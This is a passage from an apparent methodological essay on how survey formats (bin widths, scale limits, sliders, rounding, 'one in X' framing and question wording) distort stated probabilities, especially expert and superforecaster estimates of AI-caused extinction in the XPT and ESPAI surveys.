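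The researchers also stretched and compressed the scale around zero. On the standard scale, the average person's forecast had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, a measure of how unsure the person seems to be. Doubling the width of every bin raised this to 6.1 points, and shrinking the bins to a quarter of their width lowered it to 1.1.

The reason seems to be that people used about six bins whatever the width. Someone who expects inflation between 0 and 8% needs three bins on the standard scale, two on the doubled scale and one on a scale four times as wide. Someone who fills in six bins regardless will look twice as uncertain when the bins are twice as wide. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from binned answers how unsure AI experts are or how much probability they put on extreme growth.

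Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, reanalyzed the data with a method that separates shifts from changes in spread. They found that the forecasts had moved in the ways Becker and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data.

### Did the ends or the bins do it?

Moving the boundaries changes both the ends of the scale and the partition. One of the ten bins counted as deflation on the highest scale, and nine did on the lowest. People who split their points evenly across the bins would therefore have given deflation a 10% probability on the highest scale and 90% on the lowest.

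The partition alone may explain the whole pattern. With a weight of about 0.67 on the equal split, the log-odds formula for partition dependence yields 34%, 17%, 11%, 6% and 3% for the five scales, close to the averages in the table. It implies an underlying belief in deflation of about 0.2%. That is low, but when Becker and colleagues asked people directly whether they expected inflation or deflation, only one of the 101 who had seen the standard scale chose deflation. The calculation is rough because it fits two numbers to five averages and treats each group as one person. Still, the shifted scales can't establish that the ends have a separate effect. The television experiment has the same weakness, because "more than 2½ hours" took up one of the six options on the lower scale and five of the six on the higher one.

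Four other versions of the inflation question do isolate the effect of how the scale is divided, because they keep the span from −12% to 12% and only split or merge bins near the center. The stated probability of inflation between −2% and 2% rose from 13% with ten bins to 20% with 14. The stated probability of inflation between −8% and 8% fell from 68% with ten bins to 59% with six.

No version moves the ends of the scale while leaving the partition alone, and it's hard to see how one could do so for every outcome at once. The best available test would compare the probability of deflation across the stretched and compressed scales, which always have five of their ten bins below zero. The distinction matters little for most practical purposes, since anyone who redraws the bins of an AI survey will usually change both the ends and the partition.

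### Did the scale change what people believed?

After filling in the bins, respondents said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a single number for the rate. Neither answer differed significantly between the shifted scales and the standard one. With only about 100 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect. But if respondents had learned from the scale that deflation was likely, their later answers should have shifted somewhat too, so most of the difference in the bin answers seems to have been an artifact of the scale.

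Moving the scale down by 12 points lowered the mean forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up by 12 raised the mean by only 2.6. Becker and colleagues see this asymmetry as some evidence for learning. People who already expected substantial inflation could have found the low scale more surprising and adjusted more. However, the low scale also put all positive inflation into a single open bin, which could produce much of the same asymmetry. The answers to the later questions are stronger evidence for learning.

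The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, repeated two of the changes in June 2022 with about 4,100 households. Moving the boundaries up by 4 points cut the average probability of deflation from 7% to 4%. Splitting the central bins raised the probability of inflation between −2% and 2% from 6% to 9%. These shifts are close to the American results in relative terms, so the effect is not limited to one country or one small sample.

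Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) also found that American households gave different inflation forecasts when they answered with bins than when they answered a question built on scenarios. The gap was smaller for unemployment. In *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations*, Comerford examined data from 117,000 respondents to the New York Fed's survey and found considerable reporting bias in the binned forecasts, but not in answers to a simple verbal question from the same survey.

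Expertise may not protect AI researchers from these effects. In the American experiment, people with more education or financial literacy, or who knew the Federal Reserve's inflation target, were hardly less affected than others. Becker and colleagues also cite an analysis of a US survey of professional economic forecasters, who used only slightly more bins when the bins became half as wide. Their apparent uncertainty dropped as a result, even though they had years of inflation data to draw on. Nobody ran this experiment on AI questions.

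Comparing two years of the same survey doesn't remove the problem. Suppose people's answers lie 30% of the way from their beliefs to the center of the scale, which is zero. If a person's belief rises from 2% to 10%, her answer rises from 1.4% to 7%, and the survey records 5.6 points of an 8-point change. The error grew with the belief, so subtracting one year's answer from the other's doesn't cancel it. Changing the scale between years is worse, because the old and new answers are then not comparable. The journal version, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026), warns that binned forecasts can also show changes in uncertainty that never happened.

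### Beliefs that a form cannot record

Scale limits affect even people who resist the pull of a scale, because they can't enter a number the form doesn't accept. They are also unlikely to object. Schwarz and colleagues (1990) discuss *question constraint*, survey researchers' term for respondents' assumption that they must work within the options they are given. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 will probably enter 1% if that is the form's minimum.

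The damage this does depends on how someone later combines the answers. Suppose 90 of 100 forecasters believe the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01% and the other ten believe it is 20%.

| What the form accepts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any probability | 2.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% or more | 2.09% | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 1% or more | 2.9% | 1% | 1.35% |
| Whole percentages, including 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

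*The geometric mean is the hundredth root of the product of all 100 answers. It gives very high answers less influence than the ordinary mean does.*

The mean barely changes, because the ten people who believe 20% account for almost all of it. With a minimum of 1%, the median is 100 times too high. With whole percentages, the median is zero, which reads as "impossible", although nobody in the group believes that. If all 90 skeptics moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, their answers on both of these forms would stay the same.

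The mean is also misleading here, since no one in the group believes anything near 2%. But readers who want to know what the typical forecaster thinks will look at the median, which the scale's minimum distorts.

Forecasting platforms differ in the most extreme probabilities they accept. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, currently accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. In its earlier years the limits appear to have been 1% and 99%, so an old forecast of 1% may mean "1% or less". Other sites allowed more extreme answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) discusses forecasts of 100% on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two sites that then ran public forecasting tournaments.

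One reason for limits of this kind is the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she gave 0% and the event happened, her score is minus infinity, and no later score can offset it. The Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, is always finite, so a site that uses it can accept 0%. But it gives people little reason to be precise about small probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who believes 0.01% and enters 1% worsens her expected score by about 0.0001.

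### Open and closed ends

Questions about dates and quantities need a highest value, and outcomes beyond it can matter a great deal for AI. For example, a question might ask when machines will be able to do every task better than people, on a scale that ends in 2100. A respondent might think there is a 50% chance by 2060, a 70% chance by 2100, and a 30% chance that it happens later or never.

Suppose a respondent gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 70% chance by 2100. If the scale's upper end is open, she can report those beliefs as they are and put the remaining 30% beyond 2100. If the scale ends at 2100, she has to fit all 100% in before then. Scaling everything up in proportion turns her 50% by 2060 into 50/70, or 71%, and moves her median from 2060 to the earlier year by which she really gives AI a 35% chance of arriving. A closed end therefore makes AI appear to arrive sooner,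 especially in the answers of people who most doubt that it will arrive.

An open end avoids this distortion but records no detail beyond the limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site collects only the total probability a forecaster places outside the range, and scores an outcome there as it would a yes-or-no question. The respondent's 30% could mean 2105, the year 3000 or never. Her median can still be calculated as long as less than half of her probability lies beyond the limit, but her mean depends on how an analyst assumes that probability is distributed.

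This becomes a practical problem when actual outcomes move toward the end of the scale. According to Becker and colleagues, respondents to the New York Fed's survey put more than a fifth of their probability on inflation of "12% or higher" in March 2022, compared with less than 7% between 2017 and 2019. A question about economic growth whose top bin is "more than 10% a year" would have the same problem for anyone who expects AI to transform the economy, because it would record forecasts of 11% and 100% growth as the same answer.

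Some people avoid the last option on a scale because it is last, whatever its label. Adding a more extreme option at the top therefore tends to increase the number of people who choose the option that used to be last.

### Linear and logarithmic sliders

The spacing of an on-screen slider determines how much space each range of probabilities takes up. On a linear slider that is 500 pixels wide and runs from 0 to 100%, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points. Everything below 1% falls within the first five pixels, and 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are less than half a pixel apart.

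A logarithmic slider of the same width that runs from 1 in a million to 100% gives about 83 pixels to each factor of ten, so two-thirds of its length lies below 1%. A forecaster who means to answer 0.01% but misses by five pixels on the linear slider can end up at 1%, which is 100 times too high. On the logarithmic slider, the same slip changes her answer by about 15%. The logarithmic slider leaves less room at the top, where 90% and 99% are only three or four pixels apart. A slider with equal steps in log-odds would give very high probabilities as much room as very low ones.

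Spacing also changes which probability sits at the center of the scale, which matters if people drift toward the middle. The center is 50% on the linear slider and 0.1% on the logarithmic one. Suppose a forecaster believes 5% and places her mark a fifth of the way from the correct position to the center. She reports 14% on the linear slider, above her actual belief, and 2.3% on the logarithmic one, below it.

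A logarithmic slider can't reach zero, so its designer has to choose a lowest value, and that choice affects the center. On a slider that goes up to 100%, lowering the bottom from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion moves the center from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000. Spacing also affects the center. A scale for economic damage from $1 million to $1 trillion has its center at $1 billion with logarithmic spacing and at about $500 billion with linear spacing.

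The size of the drift in these examples is assumed. The inflation experiment varied bins rather than sliders, so it doesn't show how far forecasters would drift on a logarithmic slider. But the difference in available room follows from arithmetic and affects everyone who uses the slider.

### Language models on unfamiliar scales

Two papers from 2026 tested scales and answer formats on language models. Neither tested human experts, so they don't show how much an AI researcher's answers would move.

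In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave 16 short problems with calculable answers to Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 120B and Spark X2.6. The models answered on scales from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, and Jhang converted the answers to percentages, so that 6.5 out of 13 counted as 50%. Average errors were 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points larger on the short scales. Some of this difference may reflect trouble with awkward arithmetic rather than anything like a person's sense of what a scale implies. In an earlier exploratory test, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b averaged less than half a point of error on every scale, and Qwen3-8B did better on similar problems with a scale from 0 to 7 than with percentages.

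Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared two answer formats. Fifteen model setups, including versions of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged how likely everyday statements were to be true. They gave either one percentage or five percentages with weights, which Jhang then averaged. The five-percentage format reduced the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaging almost automatically pulls answers away from the ends of the scale, and the statements had no known correct probabilities, so the less extreme answers could be either better or worse.

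## How far can stated tail probabilities be trusted?

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to the researcher Bridget Williams. Respondents gave percentages for several *tail probabilities*, meaning probabilities of outcomes at the far end of a distribution, here very severe ones usually judged unlikely. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

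The institute then resurveyed the same people with a different form. The form listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in "a 1 in X chance".

| By 2100 | Graduates, in percent | Graduates, "1 in X" with examples | First answer ÷ second | Superforecasters | Experts |
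|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

*All figures are medians. The superforecasters and experts answered only in the tournament itself.*

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, at 40% on the first form and 50% on the second. A ratio of medians is a crude measure, but the graduates seem to have had a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of these dangers is.

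### Examples, blanks and second answers

The response format and the examples changed together, so separating their effects would take four randomly assigned groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X" form, with only one of each pair seeing examples. The group given percentages with examples would read that death by lightning has a probability of about 0.0003%. Everyone in the follow-up was also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the list of unlikely events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

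Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed tests along these lines but disagreed about the likely results. One expected the examples to matter most. Another thought the format alone would have a large effect, because people hear odds like "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with elections, where most of the numbers lie between 5 and 95.

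Both formats have known problems with small probabilities. A percentage below 1% needs decimals, so *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts of people may work better for such values. The same article warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because readers can mistake the larger X for the larger risk. Graduates who thought AI extinction was more likely than death by lightning had to write a number below 300,000, and some may have mistakenly written a higher one.

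There is some direct evidence that the examples mattered. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes a further round in which the researchers removed the least likely examples. Several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, "1 in 30 million" means roughly "less likely than the things you listed", and a different list would have produced a different number.

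For the graduates' median to fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a large share of them had to give far lower answers. A few confused respondents can't explain the shift, because a small group has little influence on a median. In a related finding, the *unlikelihood effect*, people judge an outcome less likely after they learn the low probability of each path to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) found that a small group with extremely low answers had produced much of that effect.

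### Is the lower answer better?

The second set of answers is hard to defend too, even though the graduates gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from natural causes, excluding diseases, was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' second answer for extinction from *all* causes was about 650 times lower.

There is also a general reason to doubt very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the chance that the argument is wrong and the catastrophe happens anyway.

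Suppose someone has an argument that the probability of AI extinction is 1 in 30 million. She is 99.9% sure the argument is right, and would say 1 in 10,000 if it were wrong. The chance that the argument is wrong and extinction follows is then 1 in 10 million alone, so her overall probability should be about 1 in 7.5 million, four times the argument's figure. The more she doubts the argument, the less its figure affects her overall probability. Few of the graduates can have had an argument that deserved 99.9% confidence.

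The percentages are also suspect, because a person can have a fairly clear attitude to a risk and very little idea which number goes with it. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%. Someone else could give the same number to express alarm.

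### Would experts move as much?

The graduates were neither AI experts nor superforecasters, and people who quote the expert medians need to know whether those would also fall sharply on the same form. In the discussion of the announcement, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament. The employee argued that most of the experts had already thought about the topic, so the question would shape their answers less, and that superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages. A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but replied that it could still be enormous. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both of the employee's points would hold, and the experts' 3% would become 1 in about 330,000.

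The tournament data give some support to the employee. Participants there also answered in percentages, and some superforecasters still entered numbers far below one in a million, so the format evidently didn't limit them to answers between 1% and 99%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the graduates also wrote tiny percentages for AI extinction by 2030 (their median was 0.001%) but didn't do so for 2100 until they saw the other form. The AI experts' answers for 2100 are more open to doubt, since nearly all of them were above 1 in 1,000.

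Evidence from other subjects supports the critic. Even the decision analysts' median more than doubled when Fox and Clemen moved the category boundaries. That change is far smaller than a factor of 600,000, however, and the experiment did not test how experts respond to a list of rare events. In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the new form on superforecasters or experts. Until someone does, the graduates' result gives good reason to doubt the expert medians but little basis for adjusting them by any particular amount.

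### Ones, fives, fifties and zeros

Even when the response format stays the same, people don't report small probabilities as finely as they could. The best data come from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of events such as living to a certain age. The answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that each person's rounding habits were quite stable in the 2002 to 2014 waves. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse.

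This finer rounding helps somewhat with tail probabilities, because someone who rounds 43 to 40 may still distinguish 2 from 3. But it is still rounding to whole percentages, so someone who believes the probability is 0.38% writes 0, and someone who believes it is 0.6% writes 1.

*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) criticizes the usual practice of taking stated probabilities at face value and proposes reading each one as an interval whose width depends on how the person answered other questions. If all of someone's answers are multiples of 5, her "5%" means anything from 2.5 to 7.5%. If she answered 3% and 17% to other questions, it probably means 4.5 to 5.5%.

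Rounding also makes medians jump. Suppose 45% of a group answers 1% or less, 10% answers exactly 5%, and the rest answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If 6% of the group switches from 10% to 1%, the median falls to 1%, even though the other 94% give the same answers as before.

In the late 1990s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that many people who answer "50%" mean "I don't know". Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study later asked some people who had given this answer what they meant, and most said they were unsure, not that the two outcomes were equally likely. In a survey about extinction, a few such answers can greatly raise the mean. If 90 people say 2% and ten say 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 6.8%, while the median is still 2%.

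At the other extreme, 7 of the 163 forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 in the tournament's published data were exactly 0, and six of those came from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. The forecasters more likely meant that the chance was too small to matter.

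An analyst who wants a geometric mean still has to drop or replace the seven answers of zero, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. Dropping them removes some of the most skeptical people. Replacing them with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen, and one in a quadrillion gives a geometric mean about 2.4 times lower than one in a million does. What the analyst assumes those seven people believe therefore affects the average more than most disputes about how to compute it.

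One psychological account could explain both the zeros and the fives. On this account, people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a small sample of cases and counting how many include the event. Someone who imagines 20 futures, each with a 2% chance of containing a catastrophe, will find no catastrophe in any of them about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ = 0.67), and could answer 0%. Otherwise they will find at least one and answer 5% or more. Their answers would average 2% over many repetitions, but no single answer could be 2%, because a count out of 20 is always a multiple of 5%.

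### Overrated dangers and missed extremes

For ordinary risks, researchers can compare people's estimates with death statistics. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die per year from each of 41 causes. On average, people overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. Their estimates covered a much narrower range than the true numbers.

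The researchers gave each participant one true figure as a starting point, either that about 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents or that about 1,000 died of electrocution. The electrocution group gave lower estimates. A single example can therefore move answers about rare deaths even when the response format stays the same. The shift was far smaller than a factor of 600,000, but participants were estimating deaths from causes that do occur and get into the news.

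This suggests that people's percentages for extinction from AI are too high, but only if extinction is in fact unlikely, which is disputed. Compression leads people to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

Research on extreme quantiles, by contrast, suggests that people give the tails too little probability. A *quantile* is a value that a quantity has a given probability of falling below. Someone who gives the 1% and 99% quantiles for next year's wheat harvest has given a 98% interval, and the truth should fall outside such intervals 2% of the time. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for such intervals on general-knowledge quantities, about four in ten true values fell outside. After the students saw their results and were urged to widen their intervals, about one in five still did.

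Experts often do badly as well. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker asked managers in several industries for 90% intervals on questions about their own business, and the intervals missed the correct answer roughly half the time. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from American financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, are a well-known exception.

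So people overestimate the probability of rare events that are named but underestimate that of unnamed extremes. Morris (2023) similarly writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but overweight them once a question draws attention to them. Partition dependence would produce both errors, because asking "How likely is extinction?" makes extinction one of two possibilities, while asking for a 98% interval creates no category for outcomes outside it.

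How the question is asked seems to affect stated probabilities more than the underlying belief does. When Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin gave people ready-made intervals and asked how likely each was to contain the true value, nearly all the overconfidence disappeared. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information each person saw, so that every question had a right answer. People were more accurate when they drew the whole distribution on a screen than when they stated its quantiles.

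An AI survey that used both kinds of question could easily get contradictory answers from the same person. Someone asked for a 98% interval for deaths caused by AI by 2100 might put the upper end at ten million, which leaves a 1% chance of anything worse. The same person might then give extinction a 3% chance. The experiments above give reason to think the first probability is too low and the second too high, but they can't show where between the two the person's actual belief lies.

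### Why track records don't settle it

A forecaster is *calibrated* at 1 in 1,000 if the events she gives that probability happen about once in a thousand times. To check this, someone has to collect many such forecasts and count. Suppose none of the events happens. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent forecasts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

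n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| To show that the rate is below | Forecasts needed if no event happens |
|---|---|
| 3% (experts, AI extinction) | 99 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, AI extinction) | 787 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates, second form) | about 90 million |

These are best cases because they assume that no events occur. A single event raises the number of forecasts needed for 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,740. Even a forecaster whose events happen once in 2,000 forecasts would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 forecasts without one, so the test would usually fail to show that her events are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

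The forecasts also have to be independent. If 3,000 people forecast the same event, they provide only one trial. Similarly, 3,000 forecasts about banks failing in the same year provide far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because banks tend to fail together.

Existing records fall well short of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Most of those questions weren't about tail events. Even if all 38 had been, and none of the events had happened, the result would only have shown that the rate was below about 7.6%, which would not help choose between 0.38% and 3%.

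Forecasting records are much larger for ordinary geopolitics. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a tournament and found that rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate. Good forecasters' distinctions, such as between 60% and 70%, are therefore informative. The benefit of precision didn't depend on extreme probabilities, so it isn't evidence that anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

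Waiting until 2100 won't help much either. The probability that humanity survives AI is 97% if the experts are right and 99.62% if the superforecasters are. Someone who trusted the two groups equally at the start, and saw no extinction by the end of the century, should raise her confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%. This is an extreme case of a problem that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described before the tournament began, which is that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

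### What a median of 0.38% hides

Newspapers and reports usually quote the superforecasters' answer on AI extinction as 0.38%. That number is the median of 88 answers, and it would have been the same if the 43 lowest had all been 0.1% or all been zero. Six of those 43 were exactly zero, and the rest ran down to about 1 in 100 billion. The highest of the 88 answers was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

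Across the whole tournament, forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about 1 in a million to about 37%, leaving out the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end. The top of that range is nearly 400,000 times the bottom, so participants disagreed with each other almost as much as the graduates disagreed with themselves.

The AI experts' answers were much closer together for 2100 than for the near future. Apart from two outliers, the 29 experts' answers for 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows that their answers for extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters also widens for nearer dates. The experts' median was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, about 37 times for 2050 and 200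 times for 2030.

Some of this is real disagreement about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. People who were just guessing how many zeros to write would probably have been easier to persuade. In a later Forecasting Research Institute study, 22 people who disagreed about AI debated the risk at length. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%, so a single median for all 22 could easily have been a number none of them believed.

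But some of the spread among the lowest estimates may mean very little. Two superforecasters who write one in a million and one in a billion might agree on every argument about AI and differ only in which number they use for "practically impossible". They may also have pictured different events. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity. A commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters had imagined 99 to 99.99% of people dying, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million alive.

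How much the low-end spread matters depends on what the number is used for. In a cost-benefit calculation, a probability a thousand times lower makes the expected loss a thousand times lower, so the choice between one in a million and one in a billion could decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Morris mentions the argument that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should be cautious and treat the smaller number as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, thought people were much more likely to write 0.001% when they believed 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, the rule would add caution to numbers that are already too high. The graduates' two sets of answers fit Pinsent's view, though the executives' narrow intervals don't.

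For someone who only wants to know whether the risk is above 1%, the differences between these tiny numbers don't matter. The useful figure is the share of forecasters on each side of 1%, and the median shows only that more than half of the superforecasters were below it.

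## How much do estimates of AI extinction depend on the question?

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 ESPAI answered two questions about a catastrophe from AI. The first asked them to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second, at the end of the survey, asked them to write in the probability of extinction or something similarly severe. Newspapers reported a median of 5%, which was the result for the first question and for two of the three wordings of the second. The means differed more, at 9% for the first question and 14 to 19% for the second.

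### Five effects that total 100%

The list question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point. Before ESPAI, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used almost the same five options in a survey of AI researchers, but their last option read "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 2016 ESPAI replaced that example with human extinction, which is narrower and easier to picture.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning researchers the question in a survey that began in 2019, and 373 answered (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives medians and means for 2,704 people.

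| Impact on humanity | Median 2016 | Median 2019 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Total | 80% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

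The medians don't add up to 100%, even though each person's answers had to. In 2023, about one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, which is why the mean for that outcome is almost twice the median.

The drop in the median from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019 may reflect only a small change in opinion. When Zhang and colleagues combined the five answers into one score, with 0 for neutral and 1 for "on balance good", it rose only from 0.52 to 0.59, and chance could explain the difference. Most people in 2019 also answered about a weaker kind of machine intelligence, one that beats the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. And because people favor round numbers, a fairly small group answering differently can move the median from 5% to 2%.

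Researchers' answers may have been pulled toward an equal share of 20%, even though the medians were only 5% and 2%. The two formulas for partition dependence show how large that pull could have been.

| Weight on the equal split | Belief behind an answer of 5%: linear / log-odds | Belief behind an answer of 2%: linear / log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% / 5% | 2% / 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% / 4.2% | 0% / 1.5% |
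| 0.2 | 1.3% / 3.4% | impossible / 1.1% |
| 0.5 | impossible / 1.1% | impossible / 0.2% |

*"Impossible" means that the formula would need a belief below zero.*

An answer of 5% could therefore come from a belief of 5% and no pull toward the equal split, or from a belief of about 1% and a strong pull. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. Under the linear formula, anyone with a weight of 0.25 or more on the equal split would have answered at least 5%, so a pull that strong can't have affected everyone. The log-odds formula doesn't rule this out, because it allows answers below 5% even with a strong pull if the person's belief is low enough.

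Everyone in ESPAI saw the same five options, so we can't tell from its results how much the list affected people's answers. To measure that, a survey would have to give some people a different list, perhaps one that splits "extremely bad" into extinction, permanent disempowerment and other disasters.

### Three ways to fill in the blank

The direct questions all began "What probability do you put on" and all contained the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. Grace and colleagues report these results:

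| Cause named | Deadline | 2022: people, mean, median | 2023: people, mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 149, 15.7%, 5% | 1,321, 16.2%, 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 162, 20.5%, 10% | 661, 19.4%, 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 655, 14.4%, 5% |

The deadline lowered the mean by 1.8 points, the direction coherence requires, though with groups of this size chance would produce such a gap about one time in eleven. Taken at face value, the means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk for all time falls in the next century. Respondents may well believe this, since the same survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, or some may have skimmed past the last few words of the question. A version with a ten-year deadline would help distinguish these explanations, because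 anyone who reads the deadline should give a much lower answer unless they expect the danger very soon.

### Why did loss of control get the higher number?

Extinction caused by human failure to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the question about loss of control shouldn't get a higher answer than the broad question. But in 2023 its mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher, and its median was twice as high.

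Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because if the two wordings had the same effect, random assignment would produce a difference in means this large less than once in 100 surveys. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but that survey had so few respondents that the gap would not be strong evidence on its own. Pooling the two years gives a gap of about 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

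The medians exaggerate the effect of the wording. With the loss-of-control wording, 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, which was just enough to make the median 10%. That share was at least 41.2% with all three wordings, so a difference of at most about 10 percentage points was enough to double the median.

The tendency to divide probability equally among the possibilities can't explain the gap either, because both wordings leave a single blank and so suggest the same two possibilities. The other half of support theory fits better. "AI advances" names no particular way for humanity to end, while "inability to control" brings to mind a familiar story that makes the outcome easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others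 how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The people asked about the earthquake gave higher probabilities.

But respondents may also have read the question differently. A respondent might see a 40% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 30% chance of extinction or disempowerment if so. Her answer should be 12%, but if she reads the question as asking how likely that outcome is once humans can't control AI, she will answer 30%. If each such misreading added 18 points, about one in six respondents would have to make it to produce the whole gap. Others may have taken "AI advances" to mean research breakthroughs and left out what people or systems later do with them, which would have made the broad question narrower for them.

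Unpacking and misreading both seem plausible, and they can't be distinguished using the published figures. A survey could test them by asking first how likely humans are to lose control, and then how likely extinction is if they do. If the product of the two answers were well below the number people give to the single question, misreading would be the better explanation, though splitting the question can also distort the answers.

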